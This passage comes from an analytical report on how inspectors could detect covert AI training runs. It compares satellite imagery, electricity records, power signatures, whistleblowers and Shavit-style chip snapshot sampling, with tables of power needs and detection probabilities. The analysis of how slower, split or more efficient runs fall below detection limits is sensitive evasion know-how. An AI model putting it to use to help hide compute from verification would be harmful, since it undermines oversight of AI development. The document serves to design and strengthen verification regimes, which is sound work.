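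Unlike satellite images, these records are available only with the cooperation of the utility or its government. They also don't include power that a site generates for itself, as a growing number of AI data centers do. Colossus 2, for example, draws on a dedicated gas plant about 1.5 kilometres away.

Satellites can detect the exhaust from a very large gas plant. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used hourly data from NASA's TEMPO satellite instrument to detect and measure pollution from the plant supplying Colossus 2 when the data center's computing equipment demanded nearly 1 GW. TEMPO's pixels measure 2 by 4.5 kilometres, so each covers more than twice the area of the Abilene site and may include other sources of pollution. The result shows that the method works for a very large gas plant with a known location, but it would not help with a data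 center that takes its power from the grid.

Electricity records are most useful when combined with satellite images. If satellites missed 20 percent of sites and electricity records independently missed 30 percent, only 6 percent would escape both. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the two methods as independent, which is reasonable for a large site in an unusual building. It is less reasonable for small sites, because a 1 MW data center resembles many other buildings in both its cooling equipment and its power use, so both methods fail for the same reason.

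### Whether the chips are training a model

A site's power use is weak evidence of what its chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data center electricity went to work other than AI. Even AI data centers run inference and experiments as well as training. Epoch AI often cannot establish which company is using a site, because many rental agreements between AI developers and cloud companies are secret.

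If a training run uses a single site, the data its chips exchange stays on the internal network. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the network traffic that leaves the building is modest and intermittent, and gives at best a weak signal.

Power measurements close to the chips might distinguish training from other work. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if a state is trying to mislead the inspectors, but more feasible if inspectors have temporary access to the code. They could then record the power pattern of a known workload and compare later measurements with it. This method requires the site's cooperation, as do the others Scher and Thiergart discuss for checking individual workloads, such as repeating part of a declared run.

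Outside sensors are better at ruling a run out, since a site with too little power cannot complete it in time. The inspector has to assume the best hardware and methods the developer could plausibly have. To finish in one year, the reference run needs 60 MW on H100s but only about 40 MW on Blackwell chips. Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, which could lower the requirement to about 20 MW. Allowing for a 1.4-fold error in the power estimate, an inspector could be about 90 percent confident that a site was too small only if its estimated power was below 14 MW. The average site in Epoch AI's survey has a capacity of about 206 MW, so the accuracy of its estimates at 14 MW is largely unknown.

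## Whether a slower run is harder to detect

A slower run draws less power, which makes its site harder to notice, but it also gives inspectors more time to find it. Stretching a run therefore helps a developer avoid detection only if the daily chance of detection falls proportionally more than the power draw.

### Duration and efficiency combined

Longer runs and better hardware lower peak power independently, so their effects multiply. The table combines them for the reference run and for a run ten times as large, roughly the size of a frontier run at the end of 2026 if the long-term trend holds. The B200 rows use EPRI's estimate that the chip does 62 percent more computation per watt than the H100. The 8-bit rows assume the full theoretical doubling of speed.

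| Compute budget (FLOP) | Hardware and number format | 100 days | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^26 | H100, 16-bit | 220 MW | 60 MW | 20 MW |
| 5×10^26 | B200, 16-bit | 135 MW | 37 MW | 12 MW |
| 5×10^26 | B200, 8-bit | 68 MW | 19 MW | 6 MW |
| 5×10^27 | H100, 16-bit | 2,200 MW | 600 MW | 200 MW |
| 5×10^27 | B200, 16-bit | 1,350 MW | 370 MW | 120 MW |
| 5×10^27 | B200, 8-bit | 680 MW | 190 MW | 60 MW |

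Only one entry is below 10 MW. Clymer's classifier recognised every data center in its sample above that size. Six of the nine entries for the reference run are between 10 and 100 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten expect sites in this range to be mostly detectable if nobody conceals them, but do not think inspectors could rule out a concealed one. They consider concealment difficult above 100 MW. All but one of the entries for the larger run exceed 100 MW, and the exception needs about 60 MW.

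The 6 MW entry applies only if the developer trains for three years, far longer than makes economic sense while methods are improving quickly, and gets the full twofold gain from 8-bit arithmetic. If the gain were only 1.43 times, as estimated for Grok 4, the run would need about 9 MW. If utilisation were also 30 percent instead of 40, it would need about 12 MW. A developer that wanted to finish within a year would need at least 19 MW on the hardware in the table.

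Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that 10 GW of Blackwell hardware could complete 5×10^28 FLOP in about 100 days at 30 percent utilisation, which scales down to 100 MW for the reference run. The calculation uses about 5,400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, more than twice the B200's 16-bit rating, so it presumably assumes 8-bit arithmetic. At 30 percent utilisation, the 68 MW in the table becomes about 90 MW, which is close to the 100 MW scaled from Epoch AI's calculation.

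### How much training a 10 MW site can do

An inspector who can find every site above 10 MW still needs to know how large a run could take place below that size. Rearranging the power formula gives

compute = power × duration × useful FLOP per joule

The table applies this to a site that draws 10 MW throughout.

| Hardware and number format | 100 days | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 2.3×10^25 FLOP | 8.3×10^25 FLOP | 2.5×10^26 FLOP |
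| B200, 16-bit | 3.7×10^25 FLOP | 1.3×10^26 FLOP | 4.0×10^26 FLOP |
| B200, 8-bit | 7.4×10^25 FLOP | 2.7×10^26 FLOP | 8.1×10^26 FLOP |

In one year, the H100 site could complete a run about four times the size of GPT-4's. The B200 site could exceed 10^26 FLOP in nine months, even in 16-bit arithmetic, which is more than any known run before Grok 3. Both sites would still be far behind the current frontier, since GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is seven to twelve times what they could complete in a year.

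Whether a 10 MW detection limit is low enough therefore depends on how much training compute an agreement allows. The H100 site would reach a cap of 10^25 FLOP in 44 days but would need 12 years to reach a cap of 10^27.

These amounts grow as chips improve. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that computing performance per watt has risen by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because operators have adopted more efficient chips. At that rate, by 2029, about four and a half years after the B200 began shipping, a 10 MW site using 16-bit arithmetic could complete the reference run in one year. To keep covering runs of the same size, inspectors would have to lower their detection limit by a quarter every year, from 10 MW to 2.3 MW after five years. To keep covering the same capabilities, they would have to lower it even faster as training methods improved.

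### Lower power against longer exposure

Suppose an inspector looks at a site n times, and each look has a probability p of revealing the run. If the looks are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − p)^n, so

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If an inspector looks n times and each look has probability p of revealing the run, an average of n × p looks will reveal it. Doubling the run's length halves the power it needs and gives an inspector who looks at regular intervals twice as many looks. If p is proportional to power, p also halves, so n × p stays the same.

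More generally, p might be proportional to power raised to some exponent k. The expected number of detections is then proportional to duration^(1 − k), so lengthening a run increases expected detections if k is less than 1 and reduces them if k is greater than 1.

The next table shows this calculation for the reference run on H100s. It assumes one look every ten days and, at 220 MW, a 20 percent chance of detection per look. The 20 percent is illustrative, because nobody has published a measured value.

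| How p depends on power | 100 days, 220 MW, 10 looks | 1 year, 60 MW, 36 looks | 3 years, 20 MW, 110 looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 0) | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Proportional to power (k = 1) | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| Proportional to power squared (k = 2) | 89% | 42% | 17% |

For real sensors, the exponent probably varies with site size. A photograph that clearly shows the cooling equipment of a 60 MW site would also show that of a 220 MW site, so p may hardly change between them. But p falls steeply near the limit of what the sensor can distinguish. Clymer's small sample fits this pattern.

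For satellite images, stretching the reference run from 100 days to three years might therefore help the inspector, because the site would still draw 20 MW, which is above the 10 MW limit. Slowing a smaller run could bring it below that limit. On H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 12 MW if it lasts one year and 4 MW if it lasts three. Suppose each look has a 20 percent chance of revealing a site above 10 MW but only a 0.2 percent chance of revealing one at 4 MW. The inspector would almost certainly detect the one-year run, but would have only a 20 percent chance of detecting the three-year run, even with three times as many looks.

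More efficient hardware lowers power without giving the inspector more chances to look. If p is proportional to power, switching the 100-day reference run from H100s to B200s reduces the chance of detection from 89 to 73 percent. The full 8-bit gain reduces it to 47 percent. Lengthening the run after that would make little difference.

A lower detection limit also spreads the inspector's effort over more sites, so the same run is inspected less often, even if each inspection is as good as before. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers above 1 MW; the lower figure is the upper estimate for those above 10 MW. An inspectorate that could make 10,000 site inspections a year would visit each data center more than seven times a year if there were 1,325, but only once every three years if there were 30,000.

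Slower runs leave governments more time to respond. In the proportional case, the chance of detection reaches 50 percent about one month into the 100-day run, which leaves about two months to stop it. The one-year run reaches that point after about four months, leaving eight, and the three-year run after about one year, leaving two. Stopping a run before it finishes matters because a developer can copy a finished model's parameters undetectably, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out.

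### When more looks add little

The calculation overstates the value of repeated looks if they all have the same weakness. Ten images of a building show the same roof and fans, so an analyst who mistakes the building for a warehouse in the first image may well make the same mistake in the tenth.

Suppose half of all suitable buildings look so ordinary that an analyst never flags them, and each image of the other half has a 40 percent chance of raising suspicion. The average chance per image is 20 percent, as before. But the chance of detection is 50 percent after ten images, instead of 89, and still 50 percent after 110. Extra images help only with the buildings that the analyst was already likely to find.

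Errors in power estimates based on cooling equipment persist for the same reason. If the analyst assumes the wrong capacity for a type of chiller, counting the chillers again next month will give the same wrong estimate.

Continuous electricity readings have this problem too. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data center's electricity meter readings and tested whether software could recognise a training run. When the simulated operator tried to avoid detection, the software still flagged most runs within a day. But it would never have flagged some runs, however long the monitoring lasted, because the features that made them hard to recognise were present in every reading. The simulations have not yet been checked against measurements from a real data center, so the detection rates are provisional.

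Repeated looks also produce more false alarms. If an ordinary building has a 1 percent chance of looking suspicious each time, and the errors are independent, it has a 10 percent chance of looking suspicious at least once in ten looks and a 67 percent chance in 110. An inspector who watches for three years therefore needs stronger evidence than a single suspicious image before acting. Kimpson and colleagues use a statistical test designed to keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, no matter how long the monitoring lasts.

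A different kind of evidence, such as an electricity record or a site visit, usually adds more than another image.

### Construction and staff

Because photographs can reveal a site while it is being built, the time available for detection includes construction as well as the run.

Construction time weakens the argument that a slow run is more exposed. If construction takes two years, a site is visible for about 2.3 years by the end of a 100-day run and for five years by the end of a three-year run. The longer run lasts 11 times as long, but its site is visible for only 2.2 times as long. If p were proportional to the site's planned power throughout, the expected number of detections would fall from 17 for the 100-day site to about 3 for the three-year site, instead of staying the same. Thermal images and electricity records depend on the load itself, so most of the useful looks with these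 methods still come during the run.

People who work on a run can reveal it however much power it draws. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance, including three that rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The paper includes satellite images only as a supplement, because they are less robust.

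It is unclear how well methods that rely on people would detect a slower run. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A smaller site has fewer employees who could report it, but a longer run gives them more time to change jobs or change their minds. If the number of employees were proportional to the number of chips, a fast run and a slow one would take the same total working time. In practice, a site needs some minimum number of engineers and technicians however few chips it has, so a very slow run probably takes more.

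Nuclear weapons programmes offer a rough precedent. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) treats discoveries of covert programmes from 1991 to 2024 as random events with a constant average rate of 0.11 a year, or one every nine years. With a constant rate r, the chance of at least one discovery in t years is

chance of discovery = 1 − e^(−r × t)

At 0.11 a year, this gives 3 percent for 100 days, 10 percent for one year and 28 percent for three years. A covert training run might face a very different rate. The nuclear figure counts discoveries across the world, so it does not give the chance that inspectors will find any particular programme, and it cannot include programmes that nobody has discovered.

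The history of nuclear inspections suggests that a programme can come to light even when inspectors miss its buildings. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the early inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The weapons programmes behind those undeclared sites were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon, though the abandoned ones are not evidence of successful detection.

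### Inspecting chips instead of buildings

A run can also take place inside a large, declared data center that does other work. The three-year reference run's 20 MW would be 2 percent of the power of a 1 GW site, so inspectors would learn almost nothing about the run from finding the building. Shavit proposes checking what the chips have been used for instead.

Each chip would save snapshots of the model parameters in its memory at random times and record a digital fingerprint of each snapshot. The owner would have to say which training run each fingerprint came from and provide evidence that inspectors could check. Inspectors would then choose chips at random from a complete list, examine their records and look for signs of tampering. Finding a single chip with a snapshot from a prohibited run would be enough to expose the run.

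The number of chips to inspect depends on the share of the owner's chips that took part in the run. For a run that lasts one inspection period,

chips to inspect = ln(1 − desired chance of detection) ÷ ln(1 − share of chips in the run × chance that a chip has a snapshot)

Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip has a 95 percent chance of saving at least one in 30 days. If a run used 1 percent of an owner's chips, inspectors would need to examine about 240 chips to have a 90 percent chance of detecting it.

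Larger runs use more chips, so inspectors can catch them with smaller samples. The table gives Shavit's results for a 90 percent chance of detection, assuming a 30-day run on H100s at their full rated speed.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips owned | Inspections a year, 10 million chips owned |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1×10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6×10^24 (PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
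| 9.9×10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3×10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

The required number of inspections rises in proportion to the number of chips owned and is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the run. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million AI chips. Inspectors sampling from all of them would need about 100 inspections a month, or 1,200 a year, for the reference run at 40 percent utilisation. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so two inspectors could do this.

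Detecting smaller runs would take many more people. Shavit estimates that catching runs of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

Stretching a run over a longer period makes almost no difference to the chance that this method detects it. A three-year reference run would use only 13,400 of the 20.2 million chips, so 100 inspections in one month would have about a 6 percent chance of exposing it. Over three years of monthly inspections, the chance would again reach about 90 percent. Each month's inspections are much closer to independent than repeated satellite images are, because inspectors draw a new random sample of chips each time. Shavit tested runs stretched by up to 100 times and found that the chance of detection fell by less than 5 percent.

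The method works only if inspectors have a complete list of chips, because they cannot sample an unlisted chip, however long it runs. About a million chips may have no traceable owner. If they were all H100s in a single cluster, they could complete the reference run in 15 days. Many existing chips also lack the security features that Shavit's method requires, and owners may be unable to add them.

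Runs just above a legal limit are also harder to detect, because a snapshot from early in a prohibited run looks like one from a smaller, legal run. Shavit's scheme therefore guarantees detection at the chosen probability only for runs of at least twice the limit. Inspectors could extend the guarantee to all prohibited runs by setting their own target at half the legal limit, which would require about twice as many inspections.

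Because a complete list matters, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on searches for secret data centers. Tracking is practical because only a few companies make advanced AI chips and their main components. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if tracking covered every new chip, inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only at the start of an agreement, to find existing chips.

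### Splitting a run across sites

If a developer splits a run equally among several data centers, each site needs the total power divided by the number of sites. Ten sites sharing the 100-day reference run would need 22 MW each. Together they would still need 146,000 chips, 220 MW and 527 GWh, plus a little more for the connections between them.

Splitting a training run across distant sites could slow it only slightly. Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10 GW run across 23 sites linked by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Exchanging results between the sites after each training step would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. In a smaller, real test in 2025, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart.

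Those results depend on dedicated fibre with very high capacity. Epoch AI calculates that in under a second, an ordinary business internet connection could send the corrections for a model of only 560 million parameters. Linking sites also adds equipment that can fail and requires permits in several places, so Epoch AI expects developers to prefer a single large campus if they can get enough power for it. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes such networks as likely to be used to combine ten gigawatt-scale sites into one 10 GW run.

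For outside sensors, splitting a run across sites has much the same effect as stretching it over time. If the chance of detecting a site is proportional to its power, ten sites with a tenth of the power each give the same expected number of detections as one large site. Splitting makes the run harder to detect if it brings each site below a sensor's detection limit, but it doesn't give inspectors more time to respond, as a longer run does.

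Shavit's sampling method works the same way whether the chips are in one building or many, as long as they are all on the list. If several owners each contributed a small share of their chips to one run, inspectors would have to sample from all the owners' chips as a single stock. That would take many more inspections than checking one owner, so Shavit considers this approach feasible only for the largest runs.
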